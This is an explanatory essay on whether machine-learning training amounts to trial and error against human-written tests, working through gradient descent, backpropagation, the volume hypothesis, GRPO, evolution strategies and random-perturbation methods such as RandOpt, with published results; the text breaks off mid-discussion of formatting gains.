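# Is machine learning a form of intelligence, or trial and error against human-written tests?

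## What exactly does the sceptical claim say?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The systems that most people now call AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built on neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A modern language model has billions of these numbers, and a process called training sets them, so nobody picks their values by hand.

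People have long disagreed about whether trial and error can produce intelligence. The disagreement matters more now because some researchers believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A common reply is that this fear rests on a misunderstanding of how AI systems are made. On this view, training is trial and error, a process of proposing variants without knowing which will work, scoring them, and keeping the better ones.

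The sceptical claim has no canonical text, but a strong version goes roughly like this. Engineers supply the parts, computers try enormous numbers of combinations of parts and settings, and the engineers keep whatever does best on a test they also wrote. Given enough computing power, this search will find something that passes, whether or not it understands the material, just as a thief can open a combination lock by trying every combination. A high score is then poor evidence of intelligence, because the search selected for the score. The arguments about existential risk concern a machine that understands the world and pursues aims in it, so they are about a different kind of thing. A sceptic who reasons this way can still grant that the products are useful.

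The argument contains five statements:

1. Training is random.
2. Training combines tools that people specified.
3. Training keeps whatever scores best on a test that people wrote.
4. The result is therefore not intelligence.
5. The result therefore differs in kind from what existential-risk arguments fear.

The statements about randomness, tools and tests describe an engineering process, and anyone with the training code can check them. The two conclusions need further support. "Not intelligence" follows only if no search of this sort could ever produce intelligence, and "different in kind" depends on what the risk arguments assume. The sceptical argument also relies far more on the claim about the test than on the claim about randomness. A sceptic who learned that training is not random could drop the word "random" and keep most of the argument, since a mechanical process for improving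 a human-written score would support it nearly as well.

### Published relatives of the claim

The best-known precursor to the sceptical claim comes from Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called the achievements of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) "just curve fitting", though he added that the fitting was complex and that its success had impressed him. Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* quotes him as saying that the method gave us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". His reason was that training had not given the machines a model of cause and effect, which he expected later machines to have.

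Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that it began as a marketing phrase and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Sara Talpos also interviewed her and four other experts for the magazine Undark in September 2026. According to Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Bender said the difference between people and machines is that people attach meaning to words. Downes, who thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same, complained that the panel never explained how people do this.

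The critic Eryk Salvaggio comes closest to making the complaint about tests. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), he calls it circular to build a system with the same tests that later judge it. He mainly means the test of whether a machine's language resembles a thinking person's, which is broader than any exam with a marking scheme. He was responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to the same commentary in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where they argue that such claims rest on mistaking statistical approximation for intelligence.

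These critics differ, and none of them states all five parts. The random-search part is especially hard to find in their work. The closest they come is a remark in Pearl's technical report of January 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, where he likens learning to natural selection because it is slow. In the same passage he correctly describes learning as optimising parameters.

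### How developers make a language model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version has 32 billion parameters and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 specialised chips, at a cost of about $2.75 million. Developing a leading system from scratch costs far more, hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts. That report also notes that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, so an open model has to stand in for them.

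Before training starts, people choose an architecture, which is the layout of the formula. Nearly all language models use the transformer, which has a mechanism for giving more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. People also choose the data. For the web portion of Olmo 3's data, the team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, non-English text and other unwanted material left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mixture held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and computer code.

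They also choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, went through about four million tokens per batch, so the algorithm made well over a million adjustments. Two shorter stages followed, one on material richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave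 like an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Olmo 3 first learned to predict example answers, much as in pretraining. The next step was preference tuning, in which the training data pair a better answer with a worse one. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers vary the steps and their order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

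Developers also test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

### One training step by hand

The algorithm that adjusts the parameters is a form of gradient descent. It uses calculus to find the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then changes every parameter a little in that direction. We can illustrate this with a one-parameter model.

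Let the model predict y = wx, and give it one training example, x = 2 and y = 6. The right answer is w = 3. Suppose that w starts at 1. The prediction is then 2, and with squared error as the loss,

loss = (wx − y)² = (2 − 6)² = 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes:

gradient = 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16.

The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. The rule is to subtract the gradient times a step size, here 0.1:

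new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss is (5.2 − 6)² = 0.64. A second step, with a gradient of −3.2, raises w to 2.92 and lowers the loss to about 0.026.

Gradient descent uses the current error to compute which way to move w. In a real network, the same calculation gives a slope for each of the billions of parameters at once. Guess and check would instead draw parameters at random until a draw fit the data, but the procedure never drew a value of w, tested it and discarded it. Real training does involve chance, in the starting values and the order of the data, but chance does not choose the direction of the step for a given batch.

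But someone has to choose the step size, often by trying a few values. Nothing in the example shows in advance that 0.1 is a good choice. With 0.3 instead, w would jump from 1 to 5.8 and the loss would rise to 31.36.

### Where trial and error could occur

So setting the parameters is different from choosing the conditions under which an algorithm sets them. In reinforcement learning, something like trial and error could also happen in the model's own attempts.

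*Setting the parameters.* Pretraining sets the numbers inside the model by doing the calculation above on a vast scale. Taken literally, the sceptical claim is about this step, since "random combinations" suggests that those numbers were picked at random.

*The model's own attempts.* For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can use a checker, which is a program or model that scores answers automatically. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides this kind of training into two workloads: a generator, which has the model write attempts, and a trainer, which computes gradient updates from them. The generator uses most of the time and energy. The model tries things here, and the scores determine which attempts training reinforces, but gradient updates still change the parameters. Olmo 3's developers discarded problems that the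 model already solved too often, because it could learn too little from them.

*The researchers' choice of methods.* Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is "less developed", so they ran each stage several times with different settings. For the first stage of post-training, they tried four step sizes in parallel for 36 hours, using 256 chips for each.

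Their method for mixing the pretraining data is even closer to what the sceptic describes. They drew random mixtures around the sources' natural proportions, trained a small model of 30 million parameters on each, and scored all the small models on a set of tasks. But they then fitted a statistical model to predict scores from mixtures, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score instead of simply keeping the best one they had tried.

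Software can now do part of this work. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a yield of under 3 per cent. Critics replied that such automated searches had existed for years. Kahn notes that those older systems tended to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent could write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments.

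"AI training is trial and error" could refer to any of these places. It is most literally true of the researchers' own work, but it is also least distinctive there, because engineers who test several wing shapes in a wind tunnel do the same.

### Which score?

"Keeps whatever scores best on a test" is similarly imprecise, because developing a model involves several kinds of score that serve different purposes.

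Gradient descent adjusts the model directly to reduce the training loss. People write the formula for that loss, but in pretraining they do not write the questions or answers. The model predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, and the actual next word serves as the answer. Hardly any of the people who wrote the text meant it as a test.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the score an attempt receives, and it also changes the parameters. Unlike the pretraining loss, it often looks like a human-written test, since someone had to collect the problems and decide what the checker accepts. Sometimes the reward represents human preferences between answers instead.

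A benchmark result doesn't ordinarily change a model's parameters. Developers and buyers use it to compare models. But developers can also use benchmark results to decide how to train a model, as the Olmo 3 team did. Their data-mixing experiment compared small models on a development suite made from benchmarks, and the results determined what data the large models were trained on. The team scored that suite with a measure closely related to the training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, because small models do no better than chance on many tasks when answers are marked simply right or wrong.

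Ettinger and colleagues saw the danger of choosing methods by a test and then reporting results on the same test, so they set aside four benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them until its release. On the mathematics tasks that had guided development, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9, about the same as the 62.0 of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On the mathematics benchmark that the team had held back, it scored 29.6 against Llama's 40.3. This doesn't establish that the development scores overstated the model's ability, because it is one comparison between different tests, and the gap between Olmo 3 and Google's Gemma 3 27B is nearly the same on both. But it is a reason to ask, of any impressive result, whether the developers had used the same test to guide their choices.

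## Are a model's parameters found by random guessing?

A language model has billions of parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for each of them at every training step, so developers don't have to try changes to see which ones help.

### How backpropagation finds a direction

A neural network computes its output in layers, each working on the numbers from the layer before. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus. If w affects the loss through h, then the effect of w on the loss is the effect of w on h multiplied by the effect of h on the loss.

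Take a network with two parameters, w and v, that computes h = wx and then y = vh. Let x = 2, let the right answer be 6, and start with w = 1 and v = 0.5. Going forwards, h = 2, y = 1 and the loss is (1 − 6)² = 25. Going backwards, the slopes are:

- for y: 2(y − 6) = −10
- for v: −10 × h = −20
- for h: −10 × v = −5
- for w: −5 × x = −10

So raising either parameter would lower the loss, and raising v would lower it twice as fast. For example, raising v from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 25 to 24.80, a drop of almost exactly 20 × 0.01.

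The algorithm calculated the slope for y once and used it for both parameters. In a deep network, it reuses at each layer what it calculated for the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all the parameters. That pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The whole gradient therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three evaluations of the loss, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. One alternative is to nudge each parameter in turn and measure how the loss changes. If one evaluation took a second, this would take about 32 years for a billion parameters, while backpropagation would take about three seconds.

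The gradient gives the best direction for a small step from the current parameters, but it doesn't show where the best network is. Training is still a search, because the algorithm has to take a step, recalculate the gradient and step again.

### What remains random

The starting values are random so that the neurons in a layer can develop differently. If they all started with the same parameters, they would get the same slopes, change in the same way and remain copies of each other.

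The order of the data is usually random too. The smaller Olmo 3 model used batches of four million tokens, each less than a millionth of its pretraining data, so each step relied on a noisy estimate of the slopes for all the data. But if the batches are random samples, the errors in these estimates average out to zero.

Even this noise does not seem essential. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step did about as well as training on random batches, once the experimenters added a penalty on extreme solutions. Chance still affects the outcome, because two runs with different random starting values end with different parameters and may make different mistakes.

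### What would an undirected step achieve?

Suppose we had no backpropagation, and changed all the parameters at once in a random direction. For a small step, the change in the loss is

length of step × steepness × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the step and the gradient. A gradient step goes straight downhill, so its cosine has the full size of 1. A random step is usually at a poor angle. We can at least test whether it raises or lowers the loss, and reverse it if it goes the wrong way, so what matters is the average size of the cosine, ignoring its sign. In d dimensions, this average is about

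√(2 / (πd)).

A direction can be written as a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each square is 1/d on average, so each number typically has a size of about 1/√d. A random step therefore typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient. The remaining factor, √(2/π) or about 0.8, comes from averaging the absolute values of numbers that follow a bell curve.

With 100 parameters, a random step of the same length as the gradient step achieves about 8 per cent of the gradient step's gain, and with a billion parameters it achieves about 1/40,000. Trying a million random directions from the same point and keeping the best would take a million evaluations and still achieve only about 1/6,000 of the gain.

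Random steps do even worse against gradient steps if the best step length is chosen for each. Suppose the loss is a round bowl, x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d², with its lowest point at zero. A single gradient step of the best length reaches the bottom. A random step of the best length removes a fraction cos²θ of the loss, where θ is the angle between the step and the downhill direction, and this fraction averages 1/d. The cosine is squared because along a badly aligned direction the loss falls more slowly and starts to rise again sooner. Cutting the loss to a tenth of its starting value would take about 2.3d random steps, or 2.3 billion for a billion parameters.

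A round bowl is the ideal case for gradient descent, which can take thousands of steps in a long, narrow valley. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved a more general result in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017). Their method measures the loss at two nearby points along a random direction, then steps along that direction in proportion to the measured slope. For smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false bottoms, the number of steps it needs is at most of the order of

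dLR² / ε.

Here L is the limit on how quickly the slope can change, R is the distance from the starting point to the best one, and ε is how close to the lowest possible loss we want to get. The bound for gradient descent is LR²/ε, so doing without the gradient multiplies the bound by d, the number of parameters.

This doesn't prove that random steps would be a billion times slower on a real network. The bound is an upper limit, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. If the loss depended on only a few of the billion directions, random steps would do far better than the bound suggests. Random changes to an already trained model can also work well. But there is no reason to train a model from scratch with random steps when backpropagation gives the direction for as much compute as three evaluations.

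### The chance of drawing a trained network

Guess and check is cruder still, because it draws a complete new set of parameters every time instead of taking steps. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put a number on the odds. They work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and they studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters. Suppose you drew all of its parameters from the same distribution that supplies the starting values. They estimate the probability of getting a network that behaves like the trained one at about

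1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸).

The denominator is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

They estimated this number by measuring distances from the trained parameters, because drawing networks at random would have taken too many draws. From the trained parameters, they picked a random direction and searched for how far they could go before the network's behaviour changed noticeably. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from using the altered model's probabilities if the original model's were correct. The limit was 0.01, measured on 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens. After repeating this for many directions, they combined the distances into an estimate of the region's size, giving more weight to places where starting values are likely to fall.

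The true probability could be much higher, because the size of a region is very hard to measure this way in 31 million dimensions. The basic formula for volume raises each distance to the power of the number of dimensions, so a direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that the estimate from the simplest version of the method is, with high probability, "millions of orders of magnitude too small". They raised the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat, which they identified from information the training algorithm already keeps, but they still don't know how close it is to the truth. A large overestimate is extremely unlikely, so the figure is best read as a lower bound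 on the probability.

Two features of the definition also keep the number low. The method counts only points that a straight line can reach from the trained network without leaving the region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that such a measurement always underestimates the full region. The method also leaves out identical networks elsewhere in the space, such as those that differ only in the order of their neurons. Including them would barely change a number with 360 million zeros, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 10^2,568 possible orders.

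The estimate above may be pessimistic. If you stored 31 million parameters at 32 bits each and guessed every bit by tossing a coin, your chance of reproducing the exact file would be about 1 in 10^(3.0 × 10⁸), which is better than the odds above. The two results don't contradict each other, because the methods draw from different distributions and the usual starting distribution makes large values very rare, but the 360 million zeros are not a precise measurement.

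"Behaves like this network" is also much stricter than "performs as well". Two language models can have equal losses and still disagree about many next words. The estimate counts only networks that nearly reproduce Pythia's own predictions, including its mistakes. The probability of drawing a network as good as Pythia 31M must be at least as high and may be vastly higher. Scherlis and Belrose discuss this looser definition, but they chose the strict one for their experiments partly because they expected the region to be easier to measure. So their result rules out finding this particular model by luck, but it does not measure how rare good language models are.

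### When random guessing works

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from very small problems, where researchers have found networks by random guessing. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every parameter at random, uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a network classified all the training examples correctly. Their slides about the work describe tests on networks with more than 10,000 parameters, using 2 to 32 training images. Each network had to tell apart two classes of image, either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

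Chiang and colleagues found that these networks' accuracy on new images was comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses random batches. This was surprising because many researchers had credited gradient descent for generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the training data.

A modern network has enough parameters to memorise its training examples, even with random labels. Many settings of the parameters will therefore fit the training data and fail on everything else. Training rarely ends up at such a setting, and a common explanation is that gradient descent has a built-in bias towards simple solutions. Chiang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, now called the volume hypothesis: among all the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more room than those that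 don't. If so, almost any method that fits the data would be likely to find a setting that generalises well.

Older experiments support the same conclusion. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 versions generalised far better than a simple linear model, although they differed from one another.

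Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the data grow. If random networks labeled images purely by chance, about one in 4.3 billion would get all 32 images right with two classes. With ten classes and 30 images, it would be one in 10³⁰. Real networks do not behave exactly this way, but the calculation shows why the experiments stopped at 32 images.

The finding is also in dispute. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein repeated guess and check in 2024, with up to 32 training images, and got networks that generalised worse than trained ones. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the way Chiang's group had set the starting values and scaled the loss. But Yang and colleagues (2026) used techniques from molecular physics to estimate the volumes on much larger datasets, and mostly found support for the volume hypothesis.

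### Why a random network might generalise

One possible explanation is that a network with random parameters does not compute a random function. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave small, untrained networks random parameters and evaluated each one on a grid of inputs. When a network has two inputs, its outputs form a greyscale picture. The researchers measured each picture's complexity by how quickly its brightness varied, the degree of polynomial needed to describe it, and how well a standard algorithm could compress it.

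Virtually all networks built with a common component called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produced simple, smooth pictures. Such networks can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted parameters, which a random draw is unlikely to produce but gradient descent can find. The same bias toward simplicity appeared in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Teney and colleagues gave it random parameters and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, which were fairly repetitive, unlike truly random sequences.

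This preference depends on the architecture. Networks with some other components produced much more complicated functions when they had more layers or larger parameters. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simplicity. With random parameters, its pictures looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it to fit data, but it was practically useless on new cases, and they could not reproduce Chiang's result with it. So to generalise well, a network must fit the data and also be of a kind in which simple functions are common.

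A bias towards simple functions can make a network fail on new cases. Teney and colleagues trained networks on a task based on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which the right answer flips back and forth as the sum increases. On the versions that flipped most often, ReLU networks fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases, while networks biased towards more complicated functions could succeed.

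*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) has since proved a version of the volume idea for ReLU networks. It considers a learner that picks uniformly at random among the settings of a large network that fit the data. If a much smaller network could explain the data, the large network can imitate it in an enormous number of ways, because most of the large network's extra parameters can take many values without affecting the result. With enough data, these imitations outnumber the settings that fit the training data by accident.

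If the small network has width w and depth d (the number of neurons per layer and the number of layers), the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples, then with high probability the error rate on new cases is at most of the order of

wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithms and some constants. For example, let the small network have 3 layers of 10 neurons and the large one 30 layers of 1,000. The numerator is then 900,000, compared with about 30 million parameters in the large network. The random learner would need a lot of data, but far less than the size of the large network suggests. A similar result holds even if someone has corrupted some of the labels.

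However, Madhow and Wang say that their learner "cannot be feasibly implemented". They use it to find out how much generalisation remains when the selection rule has no preference for simplicity.

### Where random guessing falls behind

The strength of the volume effect depends on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the model multiplies several tables of numbers to recover a hidden table from limited information. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the tables being multiplied get wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, and generalises better as more tables are multiplied.

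For example, suppose the first row of a hidden table is 2, 4 and the second is 3 and a missing number. If one row is a multiple of the other, which is the simplest kind of structure, the missing number must be 6. When we multiply very wide random tables, the entries of the result behave like independent random numbers, so we can't use three of them to predict the fourth. But the more random tables we multiply, the closer the rows of the result come to being multiples of each other, so a long product has the right structure before any training. This setting is much simpler than a language model, and it shows only that the answer isn't the same for all networks.

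The amount of data matters too. Fan and colleagues trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST images, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth. All three networks fit the smallest dataset. The network trained only on that dataset occupied the largest region of parameter settings that fit it, and was the worst at recognising new digits. The networks trained on more data occupied smaller regions and were much better. So good solutions existed for the small dataset, but they were rare, and training on that dataset never found them. Adding data shrank the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones. The pattern was less clear on some artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic.

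Pakman and colleagues suspected that dataset size could explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since Peleg and Hein had used very small datasets and Yang's group had used large ones. Pakman's group tested three kinds of network on 30, 300 and 600 training images, using MNIST digits and a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Each parameter could only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite, but with about 76,000 parameters or more, there were far too many to count directly.

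They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, in runs that took up to 645 hours. The algorithm walks randomly through the possible networks, flipping a few parameters at a time, and becomes less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited often. The walk therefore reaches rare accuracy levels as well as common ones, and its record of visits shows how common each level is. Among networks that got every training image right, the counts peaked sharply at one level of test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from that group would almost certainly score close to that level.

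These results are the percentages of new images that the basic network classified correctly. Guessing at random among the ten categories would give 10 per cent.

| Training images | Digits: random network that fits | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random network that fits | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
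| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent did better than the random networks in every comparison, but its lead fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. With a deeper network on the digits, the lead fell from about 26 points to 8 but then rose to nearly 13. Doubling the number of neurons in one layer slightly improved the random networks in five of six comparisons, which differs from the effect of width in the matrix-factorisation proof.

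Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent contributes most to generalisation when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. This is plausible, but the experiments used 600 small images, whereas modern language models train on trillions of tokens. The experiments also restricted each parameter to two values, which ordinary networks do not. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether the gap would close completely for a modern language model.

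### Finding a network and explaining why it works

The sceptical claim conflates how developers find a network that fits the data with why that network also does well on new data. Developers find the network by calculating a direction in which to adjust its parameters and moving them that way. The dispute over the volume hypothesis is about why the network does well on new data. In Scherlis and Belrose's account, the training algorithm lowers the loss, while the architecture makes simple functions common among the networks that fit the data. If they are right, gradient descent contributes less to generalisation than many researchers have thought. It would still be indispensable, because networks that fit the data are extremely rare.

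The volume hypothesis also counts against the sceptic's comparison with a combination lock. A thief who opens one lock by trying every combination has learned nothing about the next lock. But in Pakman's basic design, the typical random network that fit 600 digits also classified 75 per cent of new digits correctly, although it was selected only for fitting the 600. Recognising digits is a long way from intelligence, but if a network chosen at random from those that pass a test can handle cases that were not on the test, the randomness of a search is a poor reason to dismiss what it finds.

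## When does a model learn by trying things and keeping what scores well?

The sceptic's description fits reinforcement learning much better than pretraining. In pretraining, the text supplies the right next token, so the model doesn't have to try anything. In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, a checker typically returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The checker doesn't supply a solution to imitate, and because every wrong answer scores 0, the score doesn't show which ones are nearly correct. So the model has to write some answers before it has anything to learn from.

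### One step with eight answers

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the standard algorithm for this kind of training. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage". Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) is

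advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

- for each correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects the probability of each answer. The algorithm multiplies each effect by that answer's advantage, averages the results, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

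We can follow this step in a model with one parameter, s. Let the model choose a good method with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and a bad method otherwise, and suppose that only the good method gives the correct answer. If p is 0.25, then s is −1.10. As s rises, the logarithm of the good method's probability rises at a rate of 1 − p = 0.75, and that of the bad method falls at a rate of p = 0.25. The average over the eight answers is

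(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43.

With a step size of 1, s rises to −0.67 and the chance of choosing the good method rises from 25 to 34 per cent. Real training takes far smaller steps and averages over many problems at once.

Nobody knew which of the eight answers would be right until the checker marked them, so that part is trial and error. But the algorithm calculated the change to s, just as it would in pretraining.

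Earlier training also guides the attempts by making sensible answers likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model choosing tokens at random would almost never get two out of eight right.

A model still learns much less from an answer under GRPO than from a passage of the same length in pretraining. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless or mistaken step, training makes that step more likely too. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the useful steps from the others. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens about 10 per cent of the time if the model solves the problem on one attempt in four, and 92 per cent of the time if it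 solves it on one in a hundred. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that the shortage of rewards is particularly severe when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

### Evolution strategies

A model can also be trained without backpropagation, by trying random changes to its parameters. Evolution strategies are an old family of methods that work this way. In each round, the algorithm makes several copies of the model and adds a different small random change to every parameter in each copy. It scores the copies, then adds all the random changes to the original model, each multiplied by how far its copy scored above or below the average. The model therefore moves towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt.

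In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method on language models with up to 8 billion parameters and needed only 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The method raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. GRPO reached 54.2 per cent at best, and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, reached 55.1. The evolution strategy beat both on all seven models.

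This is surprising, since a random direction among billions is almost useless when training from scratch. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions may matter once a model has been pretrained. If so, a random change can be fairly large without doing much harm, because most of it is in directions that barely affect the model. The small useful part can then be large enough to help.

### Five thousand guesses and a vote

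An evolution strategy still improves the model step by step. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, removed the steps too. Their procedure, RandOpt, is very close to what the sceptic describes:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and add random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of training problems, usually 200.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the best scores.
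4. Give each new problem to all 50 and take the most common answer.

No guess depends on the result of any other guess. Gan and Isola tested this on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo 3 families. Four of the seven tasks were mathematical, and the others were writing short programs, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They gave every method the same amount of computing power for training. These are the results, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which had already been through post-training:

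| Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
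| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

RandOpt came first on five tasks out of seven. On the face of it, 5,000 blind guesses did better than reinforcement learning.

However, RandOpt answered each question 50 times, while the other methods in the table answered once. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote as well, all three reached about 79 per cent on Countdown, which removes more than half of RandOpt's lead. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compared the methods across 25 combinations of model and task. The average score was 41.9 before post-training. Keeping only the best of the 5,000 guesses raised it to 43.5, GRPO raised it to 48.8, and a vote among the best 50 guesses raised it to 56.3. So keeping only the best-scoring guess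 helped very little on average, and most of RandOpt's improvement came from combining many guesses.

But on Countdown, the random changes themselves helped considerably. Voting raised the unchanged Olmo 3 Instruct's score only from 64.8 to 66.8, while the best single guess scored 74.4 and the vote of 50 guesses scored 85.0.

The reinforcement learning results are also less settled than the table suggests. On Countdown with Llama 3.1 8B, Gan and Isola got scores of about 10 per cent with PPO and GRPO, no better than before training. Qiu and colleagues got between 43 and 51 per cent with the same model and algorithms, after searching for good settings. The evolution strategy scored about 60 per cent in both papers. The papers aren't independent, since Gan worked on both, but the comparison makes claims of superiority hard to trust, because how far random search beats reinforcement learning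 depends heavily on how well someone has set up the reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

A random change might improve a score without improving the model's mathematics. Gan and Isola checked this on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using a strict checker that rejected correct numbers in the wrong format. After RandOpt, the model gave newly correct answers to 31.3 per cent of the test questions. This total comprised 19.0 per cent where the original model had the right number in the wrong format and 12.3 per cent where its number was wrong.

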